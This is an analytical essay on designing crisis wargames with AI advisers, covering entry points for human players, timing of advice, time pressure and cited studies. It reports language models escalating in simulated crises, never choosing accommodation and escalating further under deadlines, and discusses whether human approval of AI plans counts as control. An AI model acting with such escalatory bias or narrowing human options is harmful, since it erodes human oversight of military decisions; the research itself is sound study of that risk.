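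China backed down in the game against the human council, but in the game against the AI council it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese mainland, and maintained a blockade to prepare for invading Taiwan itself. Yet the human council had decided not to fight for those islands, while the AI council had recommended preparing a rapid military response. In the debriefs, the organisers learned that the China team had judged the human council more willing to use force because of how that council had acted earlier. The AI council's tougher line came too late to change the team's mind.

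Playing each version once can't establish that a cautious AI invites attack. The China team consisted of Americans, who may have assumed that Chinese leaders would reason as they did. The organisers also did not fully separate the team from the human council's meetings, so its members may have sensed a determination in the council that a written list from GPT-4 could not convey. The AI council's record is also incomplete. In the first turn, GPT-4 ranked the goals of only four of the nine deputies. To keep the game realistic, the organisers did not repeat the question.

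Neither council advised the other, so the game did not test the effect of AI advice. It did put the human China team against an AI opponent. Members of the human council said afterwards that they would have considered, and often adopted, some of the AI council's ideas if their staff or an AI copilot had suggested them, but they may be wrong about what they would have done. The institute proposes testing this with a game between two human councils, only one of which uses an AI copilot. It also suggests having a model play the commander of the carrier group, to see whether it would carry out a human council's instructions faithfully.

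### One decision in three positions

In the second turn of the Taiwan game, China demanded that American forces leave the region and moved ships to block trade routes to Tokyo and Manila. The human council decided to warn Beijing that the US Navy would put merchant ships under the American flag and escort them through the strait. It took the idea from the "Tanker War" of the 1980s, when the Navy escorted tankers in the Persian Gulf. The AI council recommended help with Taiwan's cyber defences, measures against jamming, diplomatic pressure and limited sanctions, but never suggested escorts.

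Now suppose the same model assists human players, and each deputy has a personal adviser. The deputy who remembers the Tanker War can ask the model how many warships a convoy needs and how a ship changes its flag. The model then helps plan something it would not have proposed. The log will contain a long exchange about escorts followed by a decision to escort, and an analyst with only the log might well credit the adviser with the idea.

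If a human leader has an AI staff instead, she reads the model's recommendations and writes the orders herself. She can add an escort, but the recommendations are unlikely to mention the 1980s precedent for one. If she doesn't think of an escort herself, she will choose among sanctions, diplomacy and cyber measures. The list is long, so she may not suspect that anything is missing.

In the approval position, the president receives the same list as a finished plan and can only approve or reject it. She thinks it is too weak and rejects it. The blockade continues, and no convoy sails because the form gives her no space to order one. Organisers have to decide in advance whether a rejection lets the model try again, lets the president write her own orders, or ends the move. If the move ends, rejecting a weak plan leaves her with no new response. She may approve the plan for that reason alone,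 and the organisers would record her as having accepted the advice.

### RAND's game about thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The players could change how independently their systems acted, and did so to signal resolve. Players can therefore choose the role of humans in a decision during the crisis itself. In a game that allows this, the organisers should record every change, because taking people out of a decision may itself be a threat.

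According to an account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could see no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt submarines. When China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. After a full-scale Chinese missile attack on their fleets, Japan and the United States withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

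The game separated who makes the decisions from who is physically present in the fighting. According to the Sasakawa account, RAND considered escalation less likely when humans mostly make the decisions and machines mostly do the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. It considered escalation most likely when machines mostly make the decisions and humans mostly do the fighting, which was closer to China's arrangement. RAND also reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

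The game can't show how much of the escalation came from machine decision-making, because the sides differed in other ways too. China had opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region, and it might have escalated even with humans making every decision. To separate the two explanations, organisers would have to run the game several times with the same Chinese goals and forces, using human decision-making in some runs and machine decision-making in others. As in the US-China game by Lamparth and colleagues, the AI was part of the scenario and did not advise the players.

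### Whether final approval amounts to human control

The National Security Institute describes humans "in the loop" as those who make the final decision on whether to act. By this definition, a president who can approve or reject a model's plan is in control. Her veto is worth having because it lets her refuse if the model recommends a nuclear strike.

However, a veto can only stop a plan. The China team in the Taiwan game attacked because it took the AI council's restraint for a lack of commitment, so any problem with that council's plans lay in what they left out, such as a convoy. Vetoing the plans would not have added one. The organisers assumed that the president accepted whatever either council recommended, so nobody had a chance to add a convoy.

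Presidents have always relied on their staffs to reduce a crisis to a few choices, and people don't usually conclude that the staff is in charge. This is a good reason to compare approval of an AI plan with approval of a human staff's plan. But a president can ask her staff why they dropped an option, find out who disagreed and send them away to think again, none of which is possible with a form that has two boxes. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation account, if a machine can't explain its decision in terms people understand, they can only follow it, even when there is no hurry.

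Approval may mean even less when time is short. Burgess Laird, a contributor to the RAND study, argues in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that leaders could lose control of a crisis once military action moves faster than political decision-making. His argument is about weapons that act at machine speed, and it is much weaker for a crisis like the one in the strait, where a move covers twelve hours and the president has time to think.

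James Johnson argued more broadly in 2020 that AI decision-support tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they will substitute for human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. If he is right, giving the president more power over the final decision won't help much, because she will have stopped producing ideas of her own. A game with human players can test part of this prediction.

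Organisers could give two groups of teams the same AI plan, with one strong option deliberately left out. One group may only approve or reject the plan. The other may also question the model, change the plan or write its own orders. A third group would get no plan. If the teams without a plan often think of the missing option and the teams free to change the plan rarely add it, the plan has probably narrowed their thinking, as Johnson fears. If the teams free to change the plan often add the option, some people in the first group who approved the plan would probably have changed it if the rules had let them.

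## When the humans enter and when the advice reaches them

Designers choose when a human player enters the game, and that determines whether she helped create the crisis. A player who joins as president when a plan is ready for her signature had no part in causing the crisis, but one who has played since the first move caused some of it herself.

Designers also have to choose when the advice arrives within each move. Players can judge the situation before they see the AI adviser's recommendation, see the recommendation first, or get it only if they ask. Designers can combine any of these options with any entry point for the human players.

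### What late entrants inherit

Suppose that by the fifth move of the strait game, Merrow's frigate has spent a day under Kest's missile radar and achieved nothing. Players who join at that point can recall it and blame their predecessors, but the players who sent it would have to admit a mistake.

Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for the tendency to persist with one's own failing choice. In a crisis, this may or may not mean escalating the conflict. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes the classic experiment on the tendency. People gave money to one of two divisions of a company, learned how it had performed, then divided a larger sum between the two. They were most likely to keep backing a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

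Barkett and colleagues gave the same task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and it did not show the human pattern. It had $20 million to divide, and gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the original choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. But when two instances of the model decided together as equals, they persisted with the failing choice in 99.2 percent of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one was in charge and the other only advised. A cabinet of equal models might therefore persist with a failing policy far more often than a single model playing the president, and humans who joined the game late would inherit the results. The study tested one older model on an investment task, so designers should check their own model runs for this behavior before using them.

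Players who enter late also need to know their political connection to the leader they replace. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, a study of real wars, Croco (2011) counts leaders as culpable if they were in power when the war began, or if they took over during it and had a political connection with a culpable predecessor. She found that culpable leaders were more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. A new president from the same party as a culpable predecessor would therefore be culpable, while one from the opposition would not. If the briefing is only "you are now the president of Merrow", players have to guess whether they are culpable.

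Knowledge of the opponent is harder to hand over. The China team in the National Security Institute's Taiwan game judged the human council's resolve by its earlier actions, which a newcomer would not have seen. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the models' memory of their opponents faded with time, but major betrayals, in which an opponent went far beyond its stated intentions, stayed prominent. Someone writing a briefing for late entrants must similarly choose what to keep. If the briefing lists Kest's actions but not its promises, the players can't tell whether Kest keeps its word.

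In the same games, the software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that model's side knew this was an accident. If Merrow's frigate fired by mistake in move 4, a team that takes over Merrow in move 5 has to be told, or it will believe, as Kest does, that Merrow meant to shoot.

Some options will be gone by the time people enter. No model in *AI Arms and Influence* chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, and 86 percent of the games ended in a knockout. People who take over late in such a game may have little left to negotiate about. If they make no concessions, this may reflect the models' earlier choices more than the people's own preferences. Before using a model run, designers can check which rungs of the escalation ladder are still realistic when people will enter.

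### Who writes the briefing

The models in *AI Arms and Influence* wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 21 games, or roughly 37,000 words per game. Reading one side's half would take more than an hour. People who join a game late therefore need a summary, and the easiest way to get one is to ask a language model.

A summary can strongly influence people who read it first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people in the United States rate four Amazon products, including a camera and garbage bags. Everyone began with the product description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by some of the actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews before the summary. Each summary had a positive and a negative version, with opposite judgements but otherwise the same text.

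According to their statistical model, the summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had a similar influence in either order. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Buying garbage bags for a friend is very different from handling a naval crisis, but late entrants also usually read the summary first, and they may not notice how much it has shaped their view.

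A model-written summary also spoils the comparison with teams that have no AI adviser, because those teams still start from an AI's account of the crisis. Having a person write a plain chronology, check it against the game's log and give it to every team is safer. Players should also have the original messages and time to read some of them, since the actual reviews could still change the minds of people who had read the summary first. If the designers want to study the summary's effect, they can give different versions to different treatment arms.

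### Choosing the entry point

| Entry point | What it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The first move | Studying how advice shapes a crisis as it develops | Each team soon faces a different crisis |
| A fixed later move | Comparing many teams in the same situation | Players depend on a briefing and don't own the earlier choices |
| A trigger, such as a proposed use of force | Learning whether people stop or change a dangerous order | Some runs reach the trigger early and others never do |
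| The final decision | Testing many people on one order | Players have little background and few options |

Having players enter at the first move is closest to how governments experience most crises. It gives players the strongest sense of responsibility and the best knowledge of their opponent. But by the fifth move one team may be negotiating while another is at war, so researchers can no longer compare their decisions directly.

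Having the humans enter at a fixed later move avoids this if the organisers use a frozen history, a saved record of earlier moves from which several groups of players can continue the same game. Saving one is easy in a system such as Snow Globe, which already keeps the history as a list of events. Organisers can also freeze a game that people have played, which is a good choice if they worry that models get into crises that people would have avoided.

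A trigger imitates a system that runs by itself until it is about to take a dangerous action and then calls in a human. Waiting for the trigger during a live session is impractical because a run may never reach it, leaving the players without a game. Organisers can instead run the models in advance and freeze the runs that reach the trigger.

Selection is a more serious problem. A cautious model may propose force only in desperate situations, whereas an aggressive one may propose it after a minor insult. If people reject the aggressive model's proposals more often, they may be judging milder crises correctly, so rejection rates alone don't show which model influences them more. Players summoned only when a model proposes force will also expect bad news. Bringing in some teams at uneventful moves makes the summons less informative.

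A game in which players enter only at the final decision is the cheapest to run because each session can be very short. It suits a narrow question, such as whether people notice that an order to fire relies on a wrong missile range. It shows little about how people manage a crisis, because a player who learned of the situation five minutes ago is poorly placed to notice that the order is the wrong response to the situation as a whole.

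### Advice before or after a first judgement

People tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they encounter, which psychologists call anchoring. Advice that comes first could anchor the players. Many designers would therefore ask players to write down their own decision before they see the advice, which also gives researchers a record of how much the players changed their decisions afterward. But people can also anchor on their own first answer.

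Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who worked on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 doctors could use the model from the start. The other 43 first wrote their own answers, then consulted the model and decided whether to revise them. The average score was 85 percent when the AI came first and 82 percent when it came second, a difference that could easily be chance. The second group had scored 75 percent before seeing any AI advice.

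The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of each case that led to action. This is evidence against always making people answer first. However, the model alone scored 87 percent, so doctors who deferred to it would have done well. The result might have been different with an adviser that was often wrong.

An older experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), looked more directly at whether people follow mistaken advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven (the AI-first group) saw the AI's assessments with the image, and the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group agreed in 71 percent of cases and the others in 65 percent. For findings on which experts usually agree, the AI-first group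 was more accurate than the others when the AI was right and less accurate when the AI was wrong, at 62 percent against 66 percent. With so few participants, differences this small are weak evidence.

The gap nearly disappeared for findings that needed immediate medical care, where agreement was 67 percent when the AI's advice came first and 65 percent when it came second. For other findings, agreement was 76 percent and 65 percent, respectively. Perhaps people think for themselves when a mistake could be fatal, which would be reassuring for crisis games. But the patients were dogs, and Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after they had seen the main results.

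The vets who answered first revised only 5 percent of the diagnoses on which they and the AI had disagreed. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also made a first assessment before they saw AI advice, yet on average they ended up about halfway between their own answer and the AI's. How firmly people hold to a first judgement therefore varies between tasks. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. The vets saw a flag and a confidence score, which give a doubtful expert less to think about than an argument would.

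Players' confidence in their own judgment may also affect whether they follow advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 trials in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 percent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis was exploratory and the group was small, but asking players how sure they are takes only a few seconds and helps distinguish a minister who considered the advice and rejected it from one who had already made up her mind.

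Research on anchoring without AI also suggests that order matters. In an experiment with 312 people, *Bias by Necessity* (2026) measured the distance between each estimate and an anchor, divided by the distance between the anchor and the true value. People stayed closer to the anchor when it came before the other information (an average of 0.51) than when it came after (0.68). The reported effect size, 0.52, is smaller than these averages and their spread imply, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

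### Deciding from a pile of documents

Diagnosing an X-ray is quite unlike deciding what to do about a captured ship. A closer task comes from Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused, in return for dropping lawsuits. The participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had to write an essay justifying their decision. GPT-4o, which had access to all the documents, was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Zhi and colleagues awarded points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on whether a source was trustworthy, and took points off for errors. The average essay scores were:

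| When participants had the model | With 10 minutes | With 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, though the differences between individual groups were too small to be statistically reliable. The evidence that the effect of timing depends on the time available was much stronger. The best order for the strait game may therefore depend on how long players have to decide.

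People who had the model throughout the 30 minutes also remembered less of the documents. They correctly summarised about two of the seven from memory, compared with about three for people who never had it. A minister who can't remember the intelligence report would find it harder to notice that the model has misread it.

Late access also reduced one-sidedness in the 30-minute version. Zhi and colleagues measured this by the gap between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it, which was 3.42 for people who got the model late and 4.41 for those who never had it. Both groups made about the same number of arguments. People who had worked alone for 20 minutes seem to have used the model to find points for the other side. This is a good reason to try having players make their own judgement first in a crisis game with long moves. But the essays were scored on arguments and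 careful use of sources, and a player could do well on both while arguing for a disastrous order.

### Running the two orders fairly

The adviser should not see what the players wrote. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the doctors pasted in the case and their answers together. In a sample of these cases, the model's supposedly independent answer contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model had not seen the doctor's answers. A president who describes her plan and then asks for advice may therefore get her own plan back and mistake it for a second opinion. Organisers can prevent this by generating the advice from the briefing before the team starts work.

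In a team, each player should also make the first judgement privately. If the president announces her view, her ministers may anchor on it before the adviser has contributed anything. Each player can write down a preferred order and a confidence rating before the team discusses them.

Teams need the same total time whether they see the advice before or after writing down their own judgement. Writing an answer first didn't clearly slow down the vets or the doctors, but *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure worked significantly faster when the AI's advice came first. If judgement-first teams run out of time to read the advice, the experiment will understate the advice's influence.

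None of these experiments closely resembles a crisis decision. Participants worked alone, and no opponent reacted to their answers. The medical tasks had diagnoses to check the answers against, and nobody had to deal with the consequences of an earlier choice. The experiments are a good reason to control the order in a wargame, but they don't show which order will produce better decisions there.

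### Advice on request

In many offices, people open a language model when they want help and ignore it otherwise. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) includes this among several patterns of use, in which people solve the problem themselves and consult the AI only if they aren't confident. In its mathematical model, people anchor on the AI's answer only if they see it before making their own judgement. The usual argument for this pattern is that it avoids such anchoring.

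Letting players request advice is realistic and shows when they want help. But it makes the effect of the advice hard to measure, because the least certain players probably ask most and would have changed their minds more often anyway.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a useful way to separate wanting advice from getting it. In some rounds of its experiment, participants who wanted a recommendation saw it only if they completed an entry correctly within a time limit. Comparing those who succeeded with those who failed would still be risky, since people who fail may also be slower or less careful. In a wargame, the organisers could instead pick some requests at random and tell the team that the connection is down. All the teams compared would then have wanted advice, and the only systematic difference would be whether they got it.

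### An illustration with 72 teams

This invented design shows how the two timing choices fit together. Language models play both sides of the strait crisis for ten moves. The organisers freeze the game at the start of moves 2, 5 and 8, and human teams take over Merrow at those points. Each team plays three moves while Kest follows a script. Half the teams write down their own judgement before they see the advice, and the other half see the advice first. Three entry points and two orders make six cells. With 12 three-person teams in each cell, the organisers need 72 teams, or 216 people, close to the 214 that Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

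In the simplest version, all 72 teams continue the same model run:

| Entry point | Situation in the model run | Judgement first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 2 | Kest holds the cable ship, and both sides have only protested | 12 teams | 12 teams |
| Move 5 | Merrow's frigate is under the radar of Kest's missile batteries | 12 teams | 12 teams |
| Move 8 | Both sides have opened fire, and nine sailors are dead | 12 teams | 12 teams |

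Suppose that 4 of the 24 teams entering at move 2 order an attack in their first decision, and 15 of the 24 entering at move 8 do. The late entrants may be more aggressive because they don't feel responsible for the crisis, or because fighting has already begun when they enter. If all the teams enter the same history, the late ones always face the worse crisis, so the two effects can't be separated. Recruiting another hundred teams would only make the estimate of their combined effect more precise.

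Comparing the two orders of advice doesn't have this problem, because both groups face the same situation at each entry point. Organisers who care only about this comparison can use one history, although their result might apply only to that crisis.

To study entry points, the organisers need several histories. They could generate 200 model runs and ask experts to rate the situations at moves 2, 5 and 8 without seeing the move numbers. The ratings might cover the highest rung reached, the number of deaths and the options still open. The organisers then choose two moderate and two severe crises for each entry point, which makes 12 histories. Six teams play each history, three in each order, so the total is still 72. If teams that enter at move 8 still attack more often than teams that enter equally severe crises at move 2, severity is a much less likely explanation.

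Matching doesn't remove every difference. A crisis that is severe by move 2 must have escalated quickly, and players may respond to the speed. One that is still moderate at move 8 comes from unusually restrained play, and its history takes longer to read. With only four histories per entry point, one peculiar history could distort the result. Using 36 histories with two teams each, one for each order, would protect against this without adding teams, but the organisers would have to prepare more briefings.

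Even 72 teams is a small experiment. By a standard power calculation, comparing 36 teams with 36 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Comparing one cell of 12 teams with another gives the same chance only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The design could detect a strong overall effect of advice order, but it probably couldn't show whether the order matters more at move 8 than at move 2.

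If the main question is about responsibility, a better design is for one team to play from the first move and for the organisers to freeze its game at move 5 and give a copy to a new team. Both teams then face the same crisis, but only the first team created it. Repeating this with many pairs shows what difference playing the earlier moves makes, but it doesn't separate responsibility from practice or from knowledge of the opponent. A third team that watches the first four moves without making any decisions would help, because it would know the opponent almost as well but wouldn't be responsible for the crisis.

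### When choices carry over to the next move

When the second move's scenario is the same whatever a team chose in the first, as in the game by Lamparth and colleagues, researchers get two clean comparisons from each team.

But a wargame is supposed to make players face the consequences of their decisions. If Merrow's team recalls the frigate and the next briefing has it under fire in the strait, the players may conclude that their orders don't matter and put less effort into the next move. The researchers also can't observe how a small concession calms the crisis, or a small threat worsens it, over several moves. If the AI adviser's recommendations are harmless individually but dangerous in combination, researchers won't discover this in a game with independent moves.

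Players also remember earlier moves when the situation is reset. A team that caught the adviser giving the wrong missile range in the first move will probably check the adviser's figures in the second. A team that saw advice first in one move can't later serve as a team that has never seen any. It is therefore better to keep each team in the same order for the whole game, as Wang and colleagues did with their shoppers. If teams get sound advice in some moves and flawed advice in others, the organisers should vary which comes first from team to team.

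Branching is a compromise in which the designers write two versions of the second move, one for teams that sent the frigate and one for teams that didn't. By the third move there are four possible situations, and by the fourth there are eight. If 72 teams split evenly, there would be nine in each of those eight situations, but real teams won't split evenly. The designers can limit the number of situations by bringing the branches back together. For example, the third move can open with a Kestan ultimatum whether or not the frigate is present. The players' choices then have visible effects, but the teams still face a similar decision.

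### Moving simultaneously or in turn

In the strait game, Merrow and Kest write their orders at the same time, and neither sees the other's until the adjudicators have compared them. *AI Arms and Influence* used the same arrangement because leaders in a crisis often have to anticipate what an opponent will do. Both sides may escalate because each expects the other to back down. Snow Globe can also hide each player's response from the others. It generates the models' answers one after another to limit the load on the hardware, but lets human players answer at the same time so that nobody has to wait.

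If the sides move in turn, the second side knows what it is responding to. *AI Arms and Influence* rejects turn-taking, arguing that it removes the uncertainty and reduces a crisis to backward induction, which means working out the best choice at the last move and reasoning back from there. This objection seems too strong for games with human players. Merrow can see that Kest has moved a captured ship into port without knowing whether Kest wants to protect the crew or put them on trial. Players can do little backward induction when they are unsure what their opponent wants or how many moves remain.

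Whether the sides move at once or take turns affects what researchers can learn about advice. When both sides move at once, a recommendation depends on a forecast of the opponent's move, so sensible advice can turn out badly because the opponent did something unlikely. Researchers should have the adviser state its forecast and should record the players' own forecasts, to see whether players adopted the adviser's forecast along with its plan. When the sides take turns, every team can respond to the same known action, which makes comparisons easier. But the side that always moves second never has to decide whether to start a confrontation.

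In a simultaneous game, the organisers must freeze the history before either side has given its orders for that move. Otherwise, Kest's orders could end up in Merrow's briefing or the adviser's prompt, and Merrow's team would know something that its opponent believes is still secret. In a game with turns, the organisers can freeze the history after Kest has acted, but then every late entrant begins by reacting to Kest. To learn whether late entrants would start a confrontation themselves, the organisers have to freeze some histories at a point where Merrow moves first.

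## Reproducing time pressure and the weight of the decision

Whatever the entry point, players have a limited number of minutes for each move, and consulting a language model takes up some of them. In the strait game, a forty-minute decision window covers twelve hours of game time, so the crisis runs 18 times faster than real time, but players still read at normal speed. If an answer takes four minutes to read, Merrow's team uses a tenth of its window on it, equivalent to 72 minutes of the crisis. A real president with twelve hours to decide would lose only four minutes reading the same answer.

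Compression is even harder on human advisers. A foreign ministry might need three hours to write a careful paper on the captured ship, which is a quarter of the time available in the crisis. That becomes ten minutes in the game, too short for anyone to write such a paper, whereas a model can produce one almost at once. A compressed game therefore exaggerates both the share of players' time spent reading AI advice and the model's advantage over a human staff. Organisers can correct for the exaggerated advantage by preparing the staff's paper beforehand and handing it over at minute ten. They can reduce the share of time spent reading only by keeping the answers short or giving players longer.

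Neither distortion arises if real leaders would also have forty minutes, as they might after a warning of incoming missiles. Game time can then pass at the same rate as real time, but an afternoon's play will cover only an afternoon of the crisis.

### A time budget for one move

In an illustrative time budget, three players share a laptop during a 20-minute move and ask the AI adviser three questions. At about 240 words a minute, they need a little over four minutes to read a 1,000-word answer.

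| Activity | With 1,000-word answers | With 200-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the bulletin and the map | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Typing three questions | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Waiting for three answers | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Reading three answers | 12.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Left for discussion and writing orders | 1 minute | 11 minutes |

If the model gives long answers, this team has one minute left to agree on an order and write it down, so it may decide badly even if the advice is excellent. Long answers also put off some players in the CIA and In-Q-Tel game. The team can save time by having one minister read while the others talk, but then the president hears only that minister's version, and the organisers can't tell from the log how much of the advice reached her.

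If the organisers stop the clock while the model writes, they are in effect testing a model that answers instantly, and the players can keep talking during the pause. Three pauses of 30 seconds make little difference, but three of five minutes would give the advised teams 15 extra minutes of discussion, nearly doubling the length of the move.

If the clock stops while players read, reading the advice doesn't use up their time for the move. This is reasonable if the organisers only want to know whether the content of the advice persuades people. But in the example above, the advised team would spend 32.5 minutes on a 20-minute move, and any improvement over an unadvised team might come from the extra time. Giving unadvised teams the same pause to reread their documents makes the comparison fairer. Players may also ask more questions once they notice that asking stops the clock, and the organisers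 would then overestimate how much people want advice.

In a study of whether a government should use a language model as an adviser, the clock should keep running while the model produces an answer, because the delays are part of the system. The organisers can still release every answer after the same fixed delay, so that one team doesn't lose three minutes to a bad connection.

### Global 21

Adjudication software can also disturb a game's timing. The US Naval War College ran Global 21 for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, with more than 700 participants, over nine 20-hour days. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk explain how a detailed computer simulation of ships finding and tracking one another fitted badly with play in discrete moves. The college's adjudicators traditionally work out results between moves, usually overnight,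 but the simulation needed people to make further decisions while it was running. It also needed exact courses, speeds and salvo sizes, which senior commanders don't normally specify.

The college had a few players serve as Battle Watch officers. They followed the fighting minute by minute during adjudication and made tactical decisions within the orders their side had already submitted. Analysts then had to separate the watch officers' decisions from those of the commanders and their staffs. Analysts of a game about AI advice would need to do the same. If the president saw a recommendation to hold fire and the watch officer didn't, a shot fired during adjudication isn't evidence that the president ignored the advice.

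Compton and colleagues also warn that if a simulation takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to build the turns around it. A slow AI adviser creates the same temptation. The Global 21 account was written by the game's organisers. They had no matching game without the simulation, so the account can't show how much the software changed players' decisions. In Global 21, language models helped the analysts but did not advise the players.

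### How fast AI produces options

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) notes that supporters of AI in military planning expect it to speed up decisions and reduce the mental burden on commanders. The US Air Force has measured decision speed in a series of experiments called DASH, in which software teams build planning tools and compare them with human planners.

In the second experiment, human staff produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as warning that not all of the AI plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*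 reports that the software was about as accurate as humans. Both accounts can be true, since human planners make mistakes too.

The third experiment was the Nellis trial in which the AI beat human planners on speed and viability. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven teams tested tools there, and that the best of them achieved the 97 percent viability rate. The Air Force therefore compared its best machine with typical human performance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports more carefully that at least one of the AI tools made fewer errors than the humans did.

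Planners can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel for its route and whether its weapons suit the target. In the strait game, sending the frigate would pass every such check. Whether it is wise depends on what Kest's leaders want and how they will interpret the ship's arrival, and experts could disagree about that even after the crisis. The DASH planners also started with their targets, whereas a president first has to decide whether to attack anything.

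Producing more options can even leave less time for the decision. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A president who gave each solution ten seconds would need 50 minutes to review those for a single problem. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers at a later event collected data on operators' workload, and that one of the event's leaders believes well-designed tools free people's attention for other things. Crisis games could test this by recording how long teams discuss the decision itself.

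### What hurry does to the use of advice

Among the experiments on written advice, Zhi and colleagues' water-pollution study gives the clearest reason to test more than one time limit. An organiser who ran only the ten-minute version might advise a government to consult the model immediately, but running only the thirty-minute version might lead to the opposite advice.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, the people who worked faster when given advice first might have saved time by not repeating work the AI had done correctly, or by skipping a check that would have exposed its mistake. Giving some teams flawed advice helps distinguish these two explanations.

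A crisis game could have four treatment arms, giving teams either 20 or 40 minutes, with or without an adviser. The organisers would test whether the adviser makes more difference in the 20-minute games than in the 40-minute ones. This needs many teams, because detecting a difference between two effects requires about four times as many as detecting a single effect of the same size. Players should also rate how rushed they felt, since an experienced team may find 20 minutes ample.

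A deadline inside the scenario is different from a limit on thinking time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2 escalated much further when its games had a known deadline. It had enough time to think, but its chances to act would run out. Human players react to both kinds of limit. If they know that the game ends at four o'clock, they may launch an attack at ten to four because they won't have to live with the result, so it is safer not to announce which move is the last.

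### Emery's two Cold War games

Even under time pressure, players know that nobody will die. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery (2021) argues that abstract games make the moral cost of war even easier to ignore and nuclear weapons easier to use. His main evidence comes from two games, both called the Cold War Game, that rival RAND divisions built in the mid-1950s.

The mathematicians' game had 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, which the players managed with pegs and chips. A table gave the effects of hydrogen bombs. In one case, the target of an attack lost 50 percent of its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military. Players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by using hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both.

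RAND's social scientists found this unrealistic and designed their own version. Specialists, later joined by diplomats, played governments and could write any move the referees considered feasible. A group of players representing "nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of important people. The last of the four rounds took nearly all of its players' time for a month. No government used nuclear weapons in any round. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled "a sense of crushing responsibility" among the players, and said that people who had called for bold policies in their publications usually became cautious in the game.

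Emery's explanation is that realism engaged the players' emotions, and through them their moral intuitions, although nobody argued in moral terms. The mathematicians' game, which he describes as a step towards RAND's later computer-based games, represented deaths as a percentage. If his explanation is right, an AI adviser that summarises each option as a row of expected losses could have the same effect as the mathematicians' table.

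His comparison can't establish this. The mathematicians' game used pegboards, so the comparison tests the effect of abstraction, not of computers. The two games also differed in their players, rules, length and secrecy. Emery says it isn't certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily, and mentions that they may have lacked commitment to the game or deliberately pushed its limits. Some of the restraint in the social scientists' game may have been accurate role-play, because every team except the American one had to behave as it thought its real government would, and no real government was using nuclear weapons in 1955.

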